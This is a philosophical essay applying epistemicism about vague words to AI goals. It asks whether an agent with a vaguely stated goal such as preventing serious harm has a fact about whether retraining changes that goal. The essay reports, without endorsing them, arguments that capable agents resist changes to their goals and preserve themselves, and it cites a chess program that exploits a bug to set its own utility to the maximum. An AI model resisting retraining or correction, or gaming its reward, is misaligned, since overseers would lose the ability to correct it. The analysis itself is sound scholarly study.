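# Epistemicism about AI values: goals with sharp boundaries the agent cannot know

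## Vague goals, goal preservation and the epistemicist claim

Vague words such as "heap", "bald" and "harm" clearly apply to some things and clearly don't apply to others, with doubtful cases in between. Epistemicism is the view that even these words have exact boundaries, and that they are vague only because we cannot find those boundaries. The philosophers Timothy Williamson and Roy Sorensen are its best-known defenders.

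Anyone who gives an AI agent a goal in ordinary language will use vague words. If epistemicism is right, a goal such as preventing serious harm has an exact boundary that neither the agent nor its makers can locate. This matters for one of the older arguments in AI safety, that a capable agent will resist changes to its goal. The argument requires a fact about whether a given change to the agent changes its goal, and with a vague goal it isn't obvious that there is one.

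### Why an agent would keep its goal

Olle Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, separates an agent's final goals, which it pursues for their own sake, from its instrumental goals, which it pursues only as means to its final goals. An agent whose final goal is to have paperclips may also seek steel, but it would stop seeking steel once that no longer helped. The goals (or values) that matter for vagueness are final goals, understood as the content that sorts outcomes into better and worse.

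AI theorists usually represent that sorting as a utility function, which assigns a number to every outcome. They model the agent as choosing the action with the highest expected utility, the average of the numbers for its possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. In *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), the computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued that self-improving systems would come to represent their goals in this form even if their designers had not. His simplest example, from the transcript of a talk on the paper (*AGI-08 Talk*, 2009), is an agent that prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis. It will travel in circles, using time and energy without ever ending up better off by its own standards. A system that can inspect and rewrite itself has a reason to remove such flaws, and an agent without them behaves as if it were maximising some utility function.

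Omohundro's argument for goal preservation is that an agent judges its options, including changing its goal, by how well the results serve the goal it has now. A successor with a different goal will spend its efforts on something else, so the change scores badly. In the talk, Omohundro imagines an agent that loves books and, prompted by an arsonist, takes on the goal of burning them. Häggström tells a similar story about a paperclip maximiser that wonders whether preserving ecosystems might be a better goal. Its only standard of "better" is the number of paperclips, so it asks which goal would lead to more of them, and in most situations that is the goal it already has.

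The philosopher Nick Bostrom named this tendency goal-content integrity in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012). He regards it as in one sense more fundamental than survival, at least for software, because a program that can copy itself has little reason to protect any particular body as long as something with the same goal carries on. His book *Superintelligence* (2014) puts it and self-preservation first in a list of sub-goals useful to almost any agent, according to a summary published by the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies.

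*Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) formalizes the argument and identifies the conditions it needs. In its model, an agent's action at time $t$ is a pair, $a_t = (\check{a}_t, u_{t+1})$, where $\check{a}_t$ is something the agent does in the world and $u_{t+1}$ is the utility function it will have at the next step. The agent leaves its goal alone by picking $u_{t+1} = u_t$. The paper proves that an optimal agent will essentially do this if it foresees how a modification would alter its later behaviour and scores that behaviour with its current utility function. An agent that scored the future with whatever utility function it would have by then would behave very differently. The paper's example is a chess program that discovers a bug in its text interface and uses it to set its own utility to 1 no matter what happens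 on the board.

There are exceptions. Bostrom mentions agents that adopt a new goal so that others will trust them, agents that want to become a certain kind of agent, and agents for which part of the utility function isn't worth the resources needed to store it. Häggström adds a blackmail case, in which a stronger machine offers the paperclip maximiser a mountain of paperclips if it changes its goal and threatens destruction if it doesn't. In all these cases the agent still judges the change by its current goal, so the exceptions limit the conclusion without undermining the reasoning behind it.

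Southan, Ward and Semler (2025) raise a deeper objection in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*. They argue that an agent that abandons its goal never fails to take a means to a goal it has, because it no longer has the goal when the failure occurs. Suppose Marian wants to paint a wall blue. The job takes two days, and she will lose the goal overnight unless she presses a button. On their account, she isn't irrational if she leaves the button alone, because on the second day she no longer wants the wall blue. A critic on LessWrong, who devised this version of the case, replies that Marian makes her mistake on the first day, when she still wants the wall blue and knowingly chooses a course that leaves it unfinished. The critic looks right if a goal is a standard for judging the whole future, which is how Everitt and his colleagues model it. However, in a comment headed *How it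 could not be instrumental to preserve any goal*, Southan grants that keeping a goal usually makes achieving it more likely, and denies only that rationality forbids giving it up. Both sides therefore accept that an agent normally has some reason to keep its goal.

Actual machines may not fit this picture. According to *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026), arguments of this kind tend to treat an intelligent agent as a single optimiser with one overriding goal, whereas a language model's answers to different prompts can seem to imply different and even inconsistent values. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) also identifies a logical gap in the argument for self-preservation, since something that helps with many possible goals may not help with the goals a particular agent has. The gap is smaller for goal preservation, because the helpful successor is by definition one that shares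 the agent's own goal. An agent with a single goal is still an idealisation, but vagueness causes problems even for an agent that fits it perfectly.

### When has a goal changed?

The goal-preservation argument gives an agent a reason to prevent changes to its goal, but most changes to an agent don't alter its goal. Bostrom limits the argument to final goals and expects an intelligent agent to revise its sub-goals all the time as it learns. Everitt and his colleagues note that some self-modifications are harmless or useful, such as one that speeds up computation and leaves behaviour much as it was. So the agent's reason to resist a modification depends on whether it alters the goal.

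In the formal model, there is always a clear answer to whether the agent's goal has changed. Each utility function gives every possible history of the agent an exact number between 0 and 1, and $u_{t+1}$ is either the same function as $u_t$ or a different one. A goal stated in words does not come with such a function. Suppose an agent has the goal of preventing serious harm, and it used to leave a certain middling kind of harm alone. After further training, it steps in to prevent harm of that kind. It may now want something different, or it may want what it always wanted and have become better at recognising it. If "serious" has no exact meaning, there may be no fact about which of these happened, and then the argument doesn't settle whether the agent had a reason to resist the training.

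Omohundro and Bostrom both come close to this problem. Omohundro points out in his talk that designers may bury a system's goals implicitly in an algorithm, and he expects the system to want to clarify those goals before it modifies itself. Clarifying a goal in that sense presupposes that it already has definite content. Bostrom remarks that people often seem happy to let their values drift, and suggests that this may be because they "do not know precisely what they are". He also distinguishes a change in someone's beliefs about their values from a change in the values themselves. His remark about ignorance leaves open whether a person's values might be precise but hidden from them, or might have no precise content to know. Philosophers have long debated the same choice in connection with heaps.

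### Borderline cases and the heap

A borderline case is one to which a vague word neither clearly applies nor clearly fails to apply. Some borderline cases only reflect a shortage of evidence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Vagueness* entry gives the example of murder inquiries that stalled because the suspect had an identical twin, until detectives learned that twins have different fingerprints. Other cases cannot be settled by any method of inquiry. A man 1.8 metres tall may be a borderline case of "tall", and measuring him again will not help, since his height is already known. A speaker cannot settle such a case by decree either. Someone who announces that "child" shall mean any person under eighteen has given the word a special sense, and the question of where childhood ends in the ordinary sense remains open.

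Borderline cases give rise to the heap paradox, also known as the sorites, from the Greek word for a heap. Ten thousand grains of sand, suitably piled, make a heap, and removing one grain from a heap always leaves a heap. Applying the second premise 9,999 times leads to the absurd conclusion that a single grain makes a heap. In the encyclopedia entry's version, a one-day-old human is a child and one more day never ends anyone's childhood, so a person who is 36,500 days old, about a hundred years, is a child.

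The same reasoning applies to "serious harm". Losing a hand is a serious harm and a paper cut isn't, and we can imagine a long series of injuries between them, each very slightly milder than the one before. No single step looks big enough to take us from a serious harm to one that isn't serious, yet we plainly cross over somewhere along the series.

### The two claims of epistemicism

The heap argument has a true starting premise, valid reasoning and a false conclusion, so its other premise, that removing one grain never turns a heap into a non-heap, must be false. In classical logic, it follows that there is a number $n$ such that $n$ grains make a heap and $n - 1$ grains do not. Many philosophers find this so hard to believe that they would rather revise the logic. Epistemicists keep classical logic and accept that such a number exists.

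Epistemicism thus makes two claims. The first is that every vague word has an exact boundary, so each borderline pile either is a heap or is not. The second is that nobody can know where the boundary lies. Either claim can be true without the other. A boundary might exist and be discoverable, as the identity of the guilty twin was. And many people who agree that nobody can say which grain makes the difference think this is because no grain does.

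Epistemicists use borderline cases to argue from the existence of a boundary to our ignorance of it. Dorr (2005), in *Williamson on Epistemicism*, gives a short form of the argument. A man who is a borderline case of "thin" is either thin or not thin, and we do not know which. So, whichever he is, there is something we do not know. This argument shows only that we do not know. Showing that we cannot know takes a further explanation, and epistemicists differ on it. Williamson's is that knowledge needs a margin for error, so a belief that is only just true does not count as knowledge. Sorensen's is that nothing in the world makes a borderline statement true, so inquiry has nothing to detect.

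The main rival view is supervaluationism, which holds that a vague word can be made exact in many acceptable ways, none of which is its meaning. A statement is true if it holds on all of them, false if it holds on none, and neither true nor false if it holds on only some.

The most common objection to epistemicism is more about the sharp boundary than about our ignorance of it. Critics often concede that a hidden boundary is logically possible but think it extremely unlikely that words as imprecise as ours have one. Epistemicists reply that people collectively fix the boundaries of their words by using them, without deciding to, and that the world they are talking about also helps determine where those boundaries fall.

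### A goal with a boundary at 53

Suppose an AI agent has a single goal, to prevent serious harm. Every harm has a grade of severity from 0 to 100, and the agent can read the grade without error, so it is uncertain only about the word "serious". On the epistemicist reading, a harm is serious if its grade is 53 or higher, and a harm graded even slightly lower is not. The boundary could easily have lain anywhere from 40 to 60. The agent does not know where in that range it lies, so it spreads its credence (its degree of belief, between 0 and 1) evenly across the range.

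For a harm of grade $s$ between 40 and 60, the agent's credence that the harm is serious equals its credence that the boundary lies at or below $s$, which is $(s - 40)/20$.

| Grade of the harm | Is it serious? | Agent's credence that it is serious |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | No | 0 |
| 45 | No | 0.25 |
| 50 | No | 0.5 |
| 55 | Yes | 0.75 |
| 70 | Yes | 1 |

All of these numbers are stipulated. Nobody has measured the boundary of "serious", and if epistemicism is true, nobody could know whether it is at 53. The cutoffs at 40 and 60 are also simplifications. The line between clear and borderline cases is normally as hard to place as the boundary itself, so a more accurate model would let the agent's credence decline gradually instead of ending abruptly at those points.

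Some philosophers would object to giving the agent credences about the boundary. The encyclopedia entry reports Nicholas Smith's view that we cannot even guess that the threshold for baldness is the 400th hair, and Hartry Field's that a rational man cannot fear that he has just passed the threshold of old age. The epistemicist replies that if there is a threshold, a person who bets against every candidate is sure to lose one of the bets, so they cannot reasonably treat each candidate as having no chance and must give each some small probability. Stephen Schiffer denies that these must be ordinary probabilities, because he thinks vagueness produces a different kind of partial belief with its own rules. If Donald is borderline old and borderline bald, Schiffer would have us be as confident that he is both as that he is each one separately. Ordinary credences in two unrelated matters would multiply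 and come out lower. The agent in the example has ordinary credences, which is the natural choice for an epistemicist, who treats the boundary's location as one more unknown fact.

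## How a value could have a boundary that nobody drew

In the example of the agent that prevents serious harm, the boundary of "serious" lies at 53, though no lexicographer, legislator or programmer put it there. An epistemicist has to explain how such a boundary can exist, and the most developed explanation is in Williamson's book *Vagueness* (1994).

### From use to a boundary

Williamson starts from an idea that most philosophers of language accept, that words mean what they do because of how people use them. He understands this as a claim of supervenience, on which a word cannot differ in meaning without some difference in how people use it or in the world around them. The relevant use is normally a whole community's, including every occasion on which people call an injury serious, decline to, hesitate, or correct one another. No single verdict settles the meaning, so any speaker can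 be wrong.

Even if meaning supervenes on use, it doesn't follow that anyone could work out the meaning from the use. Williamson denies that there is an algorithm for this, and he allows that the dependence may be too chaotic for anyone to survey. He adds that no rival theory of vagueness has a recipe either. That is a fair answer to an objection, but supervenience alone does not produce sharp lines, as the philosopher Rosanna Keefe showed with a comparison to exams. A rule that identical scripts must get identical marks does not fix the pass mark.

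On Williamson's view, a word doesn't apply to something unless the facts about its use make it apply. If those facts don't make "serious" apply to a certain sprained wrist, then the sprain is not serious. The same holds for every other harm, so "serious" has a sharp boundary with no harms in between.

Williamson's invented word "dommal" illustrates this default. He stipulates only that all dogs are dommals and that all dommals are mammals. On his reasoning, a cat is not a dommal, though most people would say the definition leaves this open. Wright (1994), in *The Epistemic Conception of Vagueness*, compares this to a hiring committee that decides to interview Jones and to interview nobody without a PhD, and then adjourns. Dr Smith has a PhD. It would be odd to conclude that Smith will not get an interview, yet Wright doubts that anyone can accept the verdict about cats and reject this one.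 An epistemicist could answer that the committee has not yet shortlisted Smith and may do so at a later meeting, just as later use may change what "dommal" means.

A deeper problem is that the default gives an exact line only if there is an exact fact about when people's use of "serious" is enough to make the word cover a harm. If "enough" has no sharp boundary, neither does "serious". An epistemicist will say that "enough" has one too, like every other vague word, but that applies the theory without supporting it. So the default explains which side of the line the unsettled cases fall on, but the reason for believing there is a line still has to come from classical logic.

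The default would matter to anyone writing a goal for an agent, because whichever word they choose would not apply to cases that usage leaves unsettled. If usage doesn't settle whether the sprained wrist is "serious" or whether it is "trivial", the sprain is neither. An agent whose goal is to prevent serious harms can then ignore it, while an agent whose goal is to prevent all but trivial harms has to prevent it. A designer might think the two wordings equivalent, since they give the same result in every clear case.

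Since the boundary depends on use, a change in use can move it. Semantic plasticity is the claim that even very small changes do so. Domosławski (2022), in *Shifty Semantics and Slippery Slopes*, gives the basic argument, which has two premises. Large changes in use produce large shifts in meaning, and any large change breaks down into a series of small ones. This shows only that some of the small changes shift the meaning. The premises would also hold if a word's meaning stayed the same through most of them and jumped at a few, and Domosławski presents the stronger claim as a natural conjecture. He also treats plasticity as separable from epistemicism. A supervaluationist could accept that small changes in use alter the range of acceptable ways to make a word exact.

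*Can Vagueness Cut Out at Any Order* describes what follows from combining epistemicism with plasticity. Our language has one correct sharp interpretation, but slightly different use would have given it another without our noticing. If a few thousand people had been a little readier to call sprains serious, the boundary might have been at 52.9. Williamson's margin-for-error explanation of our ignorance relies on this sensitivity to use, which also raises the question of whether retraining an agent, and so changing how it uses its words, moves their boundaries.

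### What takes the place of use in an AI agent

Applying the account to an AI agent requires something that sets the boundary of its goal, as a community's use sets the boundary of a word. For an agent built on a language model, one candidate is the shared language it learned from, since its training text records how millions of people use "serious". Another is the later training in which developers rated its conduct and rewarded it for stepping in to prevent some harms and not others. The agent's dispositions also matter, including what it would do in cases it has never met and how it would correct itself if it thought again. None of these contains a number such as 53, but on Williamson's account they could together determine one.

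How much each contributes depends on how the agent got its goal. If developers gave it the goal in English, the agent might mean by "serious" what English speakers mean, and public use of the word would then almost entirely determine where the goal's boundary lies. Williamson's standard for understanding a word is complete induction into a community's practice, which doesn't require the ability to trace the word's boundary. An agent that met this standard could have a goal with the public boundary and still not know where that boundary was.

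Training might instead produce a value that matches the public word only roughly. The value's boundary would then depend mostly on the agent's own training and dispositions. Williamson does not rule out that a single individual could be the relevant community, so his account leaves room for an agent with a boundary of its own. But it is much less clear which facts would fix that boundary. Ratings from people who misread their instructions, or the behaviour of other copies of the same model, might or might not count. An epistemicist has to say that this question also has an exact, hidden answer.

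Three lines are easy to confuse. The switching point is the grade of harm at which the agent's behaviour changes. The public boundary is where the word "serious" stops applying in English. The value boundary is where preventing a harm stops being part of the agent's own goal.

| Line | What fixes it | Where it lies in the example | Can anyone find it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switching point | The agent's credences and the costs of its mistakes | 50, or 45 if needless action is cheaper | Yes, by testing |
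| Public boundary | How English speakers use "serious" | 53 | No |
| Value boundary | The agent's training and dispositions, and any reliance on the public word | 53, or perhaps 56 | No |

The agent's switching point depends on its credence that a harm is serious, which rises evenly from 0 at grade 40 to 1 at grade 60. Intervening uses resources that the agent could use on other harms. Suppose a needless intervention is as bad for the agent as missing a serious harm. It will then intervene when its credence is above 0.5, at grades above 50. If resources become plentiful and a needless intervention is only a third as bad as missing a serious harm, it will intervene when its credence is above 0.25, at grades above 45. The change lowers the switching point by five grades and leaves the other two lines where they were.

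The value's boundary lies at 53 if the agent's goal uses the public meaning of "serious". It might lie at 56 if the people who rated the agent's conduct were a little stricter than most speakers about what counts as serious.

The value boundary is different from the switching point, though the two are easy to conflate if we assume that what an agent does reveals what it wants. If they were the same, the agent could never be mistaken about its own goal in a borderline case, and a change in its resources would count as a change in its goal. The goal-preservation argument depends on the distinction, because it assumes that an agent can change what it does to serve the same goal better.

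### Boundaries that use does not fix

Some epistemicists deny that use fixes the boundary. Sorensen holds that nothing fixes it, since nothing makes a borderline statement true. His arguments for sharp boundaries therefore don't depend on an account of where the boundaries come from. In one that Wright reconstructs, two exact clones begin short and grow at the same rate, but one starts slightly earlier. It seems that the clone who starts first must become tall first. If so, at some moment one clone is tall and the other isn't, even though their difference in height can be as small as we like. "Tall" must therefore have an exact threshold. Wright replies that an earlier start guarantees an earlier finish only if the finish is at least as precise as the start. Starting to grow is precise, because a clone has started as soon as he is taller than he was, but becoming tall is not. Wright admits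 that this reply depends on a coherent account of imprecision, which he only begins to supply.

On Sorensen's account, an AI agent's value would stop at one particular place, but neither the agent's weights nor its training would make that place 53 rather than 54. Anyone who doubts that training could fix such an exact boundary will probably find it no easier to believe in one that nothing fixes.

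Stephen Kearns and Ofra Magidor deny supervenience itself in *Semantic Sovereignty* (2012). They hold that two worlds could match in every non-semantic respect and still differ in what words mean. According to Gasparri's *Semantic Supervenience* (2021), which opposes their view, they adapt well-known arguments that two physically identical worlds could differ in what people experience. Kearns and Magidor expect their view to help with vagueness, presumably because an epistemicist who accepts it no longer has to find an exact boundary somewhere in our use of words.

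This view has consequences that are hard to accept. If meaning can vary while everything else stays the same, Gasparri points out, we should probably accept that there could be particle-for-particle replicas of our world in which "water" refers to liquid metal or Easter eggs. There could also be two worlds with the same model weights, training records and conversations, in which an agent's value begins at 53 in one and at 54 in the other.

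Gasparri shows that simple cases are easy to reconcile with supervenience. If "red" and "blue" had swapped meanings, someone who knew the language and had to write down the colour of a blue mug would write "red", so that world would differ from ours in its ink marks. The same argument does not work for hidden boundaries. If the boundary of "serious" moved from 53 to 54, nobody would write anything different, because nobody knows where it is.

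Hattiangadi (2017) also rejects supervenience, partly by drawing on Kearns and Magidor. If there are properties such as being identical to Socrates, which no general description captures, then meaning does not supervene on general qualities alone. This argument seems to work best for names, since a world might have the same general qualities as ours but a different man in Socrates' place. It is less clear how the argument would help explain where the boundary of "serious" lies.

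### Why there and not one step away?

Rayo (2005), in *Vague Representation*, objects that theories with sharp boundaries tend to have no explanation, even in principle, of why the boundary isn't in a very close but different place. Wright raises the same difficulty about reference, asking what in our attitudes, our practices or the causes of our speech could make "tall" stand for one exact range of heights and not another arbitrarily close to it. *Vague So Untrue* goes further and denies that any fact does this. On that view, how people use "red", which properties are natural, and which properties cause our talk do not together single out one property for the word to express.

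An epistemicist might point out that people can refer to things whose exact nature they don't know, as they did with water before chemistry. Wright thinks the comparison fails because people who use "water" intend it to stand for a substance they could learn more about by investigating, and they have some idea how to do that. Someone who says "stand roughly here" has no such intention about the edge of the region, and no idea how to look for it. Developers who give an agent the goal of preventing serious harm are in much the same position. They can defer to the public about what "serious" means, but the public has not deferred to anyone else about where its boundary lies.

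For an AI agent, the doubt extends to its goals. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (Rajcic and Søgaard, 2025) considers a mouse that runs through a maze towards some cheese. Its goal might be that particular piece of cheese, any cheese, or an end to its hunger. More generally, the paper asks how anyone could distinguish an agent with one goal from an agent with the same goal plus a further detail. Behavioural measures judge a hypothesis about an agent's goal by how well it predicts what the agent does, and two hypotheses that differ in a fine detail may predict equally well. The paper argues that probes of a model's internal states have the same problem. An agent that prevents harms from grade 53 up differs only in such a detail from one that prevents them from grade 54 up.

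Epistemicists already accept facts that nobody can measure, so the difficulty of telling such agents apart need not trouble them. Rajcic and Søgaard's conclusion is a bigger threat. They hold that a measure of goal-directedness indicates only how well a formal model fits a system. If having a goal amounts to no more than that, two goals that fit equally well are equally good descriptions, and there is no unknown fact about which one the agent has. An epistemicist about AI values therefore has to assume that an agent's goal is something more than the best summary of its behaviour, and the theory of vague words does not supply that assumption.

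Epistemicists can reply to the complaint about unexplained boundaries that their rivals have them too. MacFarlane (2019), in *How to Resist Epistemicism*, lays out this argument and credits it to Williamson. Suppose that "serious" is true of clearly serious harms, false of clearly minor ones, and neither in between. There is then an unknowable boundary between the mildest harm it is true of and the next one down. Suppose instead that truth comes in degrees from 0 to 1. There is still an unknowable boundary between the harms that are serious to degree 1 and those that fall just short of it. Dropping the claim that every statement is true or false only moves the unknowable boundary, so we might as well keep the simpler logic.

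Domosławski argues that the same reply applies to supervaluationism, because the way we use a word would have to determine which ways of making it exact are acceptable. Supervaluationists often answer that "acceptable" is itself vague. Rayo objects to moves of this kind because a theory that describes the transition in vague terms leaves us unable to learn what the transition is like. Similarly, if you want to know whether Harry has left the party, being told that all the bald people have left doesn't help when Harry is a borderline case of baldness.

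This reply works only against people who accept some kind of hidden line, and MacFarlane doesn't. He imagines eleven apples on a table, ranging from 92 down to 52 millimetres across. A speaker can correctly use "large" to ask for "the large apple" or for "a few of the large apples", usually without an exact threshold in mind. MacFarlane holds that speakers intend their hearers to recognise what they are proposing, and hearers can't recognise a threshold that the speaker doesn't have. On his view, speakers share some limits on where the threshold may go and leave the rest open. That is why it sounds more natural to say of a middling apple that we can't decide whether to count it as large than that we can't tell whether it is.

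This argument applies directly to the instruction that developers give an agent, since an instruction is an act of communication. It applies less to the value the agent ends up with, because an agent can want something without getting anyone to recognise what it wants. An epistemicist could therefore concede that the instruction conveyed no exact boundary but maintain that training produced one.

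Rayo's alternative is harder to avoid in this way because it covers thoughts as well as speech. He describes a police line-up of 2,001 men, ranging from no hairs to 200,000 in steps of 100. The only evidence is a dying witness's statement that the murderer is bald. The statement gives whoever has to narrow down the suspects some guidance but no rule, so they must decide where to stop. If an agent's value is like the witness's statement, it gives the agent reasons to prevent some harms and ignore others, but leaves the agent to decide about a harm of grade 52. Rayo's account doesn't rule out a hidden boundary. He allows that "Harry is bald" may express a perfectly precise proposition even though speakers can't extract a rule from it. He also says that leaving a boundary unexplained doesn't make a theory false, though it makes the search for an alternative more urgent.

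## Why the agent could not locate its own boundary

If training gave the agent's value an exact boundary, it seems strange that the agent could not find it, since the value is its own and the agent reads the grade of every harm without error. Williamson's explanation starts from the margin-for-error requirement that a belief counts as knowledge only if it would still be true in closely similar cases.

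### The argument in steps

For example, a forester might judge by eye that a tree is at least 20 metres tall. If the tree is exactly 20 metres tall, she is right by luck, because she would have judged a 19.9-metre tree the same way. If it is 25 metres tall, she knows that it is at least 20, because her judgement would still be true if the tree were slightly shorter.

The same requirement prevents the agent from knowing an exact boundary. Suppose grades of harm increase in steps of a tenth, and let $S(n)$ mean "a harm of grade $n$ is serious" and $K$ mean "the agent knows that".

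1. Knowledge needs a margin, so if $K\,S(n)$, then $S(n-0.1)$.
2. Suppose the agent knows where the boundary lies. Then for some $n$ it knows that a harm of grade $n$ is serious and that one a step lower is not, which is $K(S(n) \wedge \neg S(n-0.1))$.
3. Anyone who knows that two things are both true knows each of them, so $K\,S(n)$ and $K\,\neg S(n-0.1)$.
4. By the margin premise, $K\,S(n)$ gives $S(n-0.1)$.
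5. Nobody can know something false, so $K\,\neg S(n-0.1)$ gives $\neg S(n-0.1)$, which contradicts step 4.

The agent therefore cannot know where the boundary lies, whatever $n$ is. This argument depends almost entirely on the margin premise. The premise holds for the forester because her eyesight is imprecise, but the agent reads the grade perfectly. And if harms of grade 53 are serious, their grade makes them so, and they could not have failed to be serious. Williamson makes the same point about numbers in *Reply to Yli-Vakkuri*, where he says that if 17 is a small number, it is necessarily a small number. The agent's ignorance must therefore have some other source.

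### A word that could easily have meant something else

Williamson traces this ignorance to language. The sentence "Jack is bald" could have been false in two ways. Jack might have had more hair, or his scalp might have been the same while people used "bald" very slightly differently. In the second case the sentence would have meant that Jack is bald\*, which has a slightly stricter standard. Williamson proposes that cases of the second type block knowledge when a word is vague.

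This extends the usual requirement, which keeps the content of a belief fixed and varies only the facts. Williamson thinks we need this extension for mathematics anyway. A theorem could not have been false, so varying the facts can never show that someone who believes it was lucky.

The explanation also needs semantic plasticity, meaning that small changes in how people use a word can move its boundary. If people had talked about sprains slightly differently, the boundary would have been at 52.9, and an agent that believed it was at 53 would have gone on believing so, falsely, without noticing the change. So even if the agent guesses 53 and is right, it does not know that the boundary is there. Williams (2017), in *Indeterminate Oughts*, gives a parallel case in which someone looks along a series of colour patches and decides that patch 545 is blue and patch 546 is not. This may be right,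 but minor changes in how distant strangers use the word "blue" would have made it wrong.

In the example, the boundary could easily have been anywhere from 40 to 60. The agent can know that a harm of grade 60 or more is serious, because it would have been serious wherever in that range the boundary fell. For the same reason, it can know that a harm below 40 is not serious. A harm of grade 55 is serious, and the agent may well think so, but the word "serious" could easily have applied only from grade 57 up, and then the same belief would have been false. Williamson calls a truth definite when vagueness does not prevent us from knowing it. Harms of grade 70 are definitely serious, and harms of grade 55 are serious but not definitely so.

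The agent also cannot fully know the limits of its own knowledge. The boundary could easily have been at 60. If it had been, it could then just as easily have been at 61, so the agent would not have known that a harm of grade 60 was serious. In fact the agent does know this, but it does not know that it knows, because its belief that it knows could easily have been false.

The agent can still understand its goal. MacFarlane, though he rejects hidden boundaries, points out that someone can grasp the claim that the Willis Tower is taller than the Empire State Building without knowing the height of either. The agent can likewise think of its boundary as the grade at which serious harm begins without knowing which grade that is.

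The argument also applies to a boundary set by the agent's own training rather than by public use. Suppose training put the boundary at 56. If a few of the people who rated the agent's conduct had been slightly more lenient, training might have put it at 55.9, and the agent would have had the same thoughts about it. Having the value therefore gives the agent no special access to where its boundary is.

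### Objections to the margin premise

Several philosophers who accept, at least for argument's sake, that vague words have sharp boundaries deny that margins for error explain why we can't find them. Mario Gómez-Torrente argued in 2002 that Williamson had offered two kinds of margin principle for vague words and that the case for both relied on an equivocation. In his view, one kind has unacceptable consequences, while the other could be true even if epistemicism were false, on assumptions an epistemicist should accept, and so can't establish that the boundaries are unknowable.

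It isn't hard to derive something unacceptable from the margin premise if we apply it repeatedly. Suppose the agent knows that a harm of grade 100 is serious, knows that it knows this, and so on for a thousand levels, and suppose it knows the margin premise equally well. Each use of the premise gives up one level of knowledge and moves one step down the scale. Write $K^{m}$ for $m$ levels of knowledge. Then

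$$K^{1000}S(100) \Rightarrow K^{999}S(99.9) \Rightarrow \dots \Rightarrow K\,S(0.1) \Rightarrow S(0),$$

and a harm of grade 0 turns out to be serious.

An epistemicist must reply that the levels of knowledge run out somewhere, even for the worst harms. This seems tolerable, because the agent's knowledge about harms of grade 60 already ran out at the second level, and a long enough chain of small changes in use could make "serious" mean almost anything. But the reply must also apply to an agent that reasons without mistakes and has time for a thousand steps, so the epistemicist cannot blame the failure on human limits of attention.

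Magidor and Kearns (2008), in *Epistemicism about vagueness and meta-linguistic safety*, attack the version about words more directly. For most of the paper they grant Williamson his sharp boundaries and dispute only his explanation of why we can't know them. Under his principle, which they call meta-linguistic belief safety, a belief is knowledge only if the words that express it would still express a truth in closely similar cases. They argue that knowledge doesn't require this, and they present a series of cases in which a belief fails the test but is still knowledge.

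Suppose a running track is exactly 100 metres long, and Ana, who measured it with excellent instruments, knows that it is at least 100 metres long. Last night, without her knowing, a standards committee came within one vote of making the metre slightly longer. Had the vote gone the other way, she would still have said "the track is at least 100 metres long", but the sentence would have been false. Surely the close vote did not take away her knowledge of the track's length.

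An epistemicist can say that Ana has evidence because she measured the track, whereas the agent has none that supports 53 over 52. That seems right, but now the lack of evidence explains the agent's ignorance instead of the instability of the word. The epistemicist then needs a separate reason why such evidence is impossible to get.

Magidor and Kearns also argue that the principle, even if it were correct, would not show that boundaries are unknowable. The principle excludes beliefs that would stay the same if the boundary moved, but not a method whose answer would move with the boundary. If an agent could calculate the boundary from the facts about use, a slightly different pattern of use would have given it a slightly different answer, and it would have been right in both cases. The claim that nobody can know the boundary therefore depends on the claim that no such method is available.

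### Words that keep their meaning when use changes

Moral words may not be plastic at all. The argument for this comes from Terence Horgan and Mark Timmons's thought experiment about a planet called Moral Twin Earth. Its people are very like us and use "permissible" as we do, to guide action and to praise and blame. Horgan and Timmons suppose that some property to do with the consequences of actions governs the use of the word on Earth, while accordance with Kant's categorical imperative governs it on Twin Earth. They think visitors from Earth who noticed that the locals call different things permissible would see a disagreement about what is permissible, not a difference in what the word means.

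If so, large differences in use leave the reference of "permissible" unchanged. Williams points out that small differences could in principle still shift it slightly, but he thinks the intuition that the reference stays the same is just as strong when the two communities differ only over borderline cases. A word with that role in practical reasoning will go on referring to permissibility under small variations in use as well as large ones. Yet "permissible" is vague. We can construct a heap paradox from the number of lies an honest person may tell, or the amount of blood one may take from someone without doing wrong. So Williamson's account doesn't explain why we don't know where the boundary of "permissible" lies.

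Schoenfield (2016), in *Moral Vagueness Is Ontic Vagueness*, goes further. She argues that if there are moral facts that hold whatever anyone thinks or says, moral vagueness must be in those facts, because neither our language nor our ignorance can account for it. Williams reports her observation that Sorensen's epistemicism has the same trouble with stable words. Williams himself recommends a theory he developed with Elizabeth Barnes, on which indeterminacy is a basic feature of the world and ordinary uncertainty is still the right attitude to it.

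Epistemicists have contested this. *Moral Vagueness and Epistemicism* argues that several recent objections to an epistemicist treatment of moral words fail. Wen, a philosopher at New York University, argues that moral words shift their reference, and holds that this fits a minimal form of moral realism. According to *Comments on Williamson Good as Usual* (2026), Williamson's book *Good as Usual* (2025) notes the practical conflict between the two communities in the Twin Earth case but misses its importance. A visitor who knew both what is wrong in our sense and what is wrong in the Twin Earth sense would still have to decide which to go by.

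Even if the meanings of moral words are perfectly stable, an epistemicist seems to have another reply. The boundary might be fixed while beliefs about it vary. An agent that correctly guesses 53 could easily have guessed 54 on the same evidence and been wrong, so its guess is still lucky. This explains the ignorance of anyone who guesses without appealing to a shift in meaning, but it is weaker than Williamson's explanation because it doesn't show that everyone must guess.

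How far the stability objection applies depends on what the agent wants. If its goal is to do whatever is morally permissible, Williams's argument applies in full, and small differences in training or public speech would not have moved the boundary. But if the goal is the agent's own, two agents whose values begin at 53 and 56 want different things, and are not disagreeing about a shared subject as the people of Earth and Twin Earth seem to be. Small differences in training can therefore move the boundary of an agent's own value, so Williamson's explanation is more likely to work here than for "permissible". The word "serious" seems to fall in between, since people use it both to describe injuries and to say what they ought to do about them.

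### Whether an AI could do better than a person

Much of Williamson's case depends on human limits, such as our inability to take in every use of a word. An AI agent might search most of what people have written, run thousands of copies of itself on the same question, and read its own weights. Kerr and Scharp (2022), in *The End of Vagueness*, argue that technology could reduce our ignorance of where vague words stop applying. They have in mind the personal data that companies such as Google and Facebook collect to sell advertising, and the algorithms that analyse it. They discuss public language, but most of what they say can be applied to an agent studying its own value. They identify four sources of ignorance in Williamson's book and reply to each.

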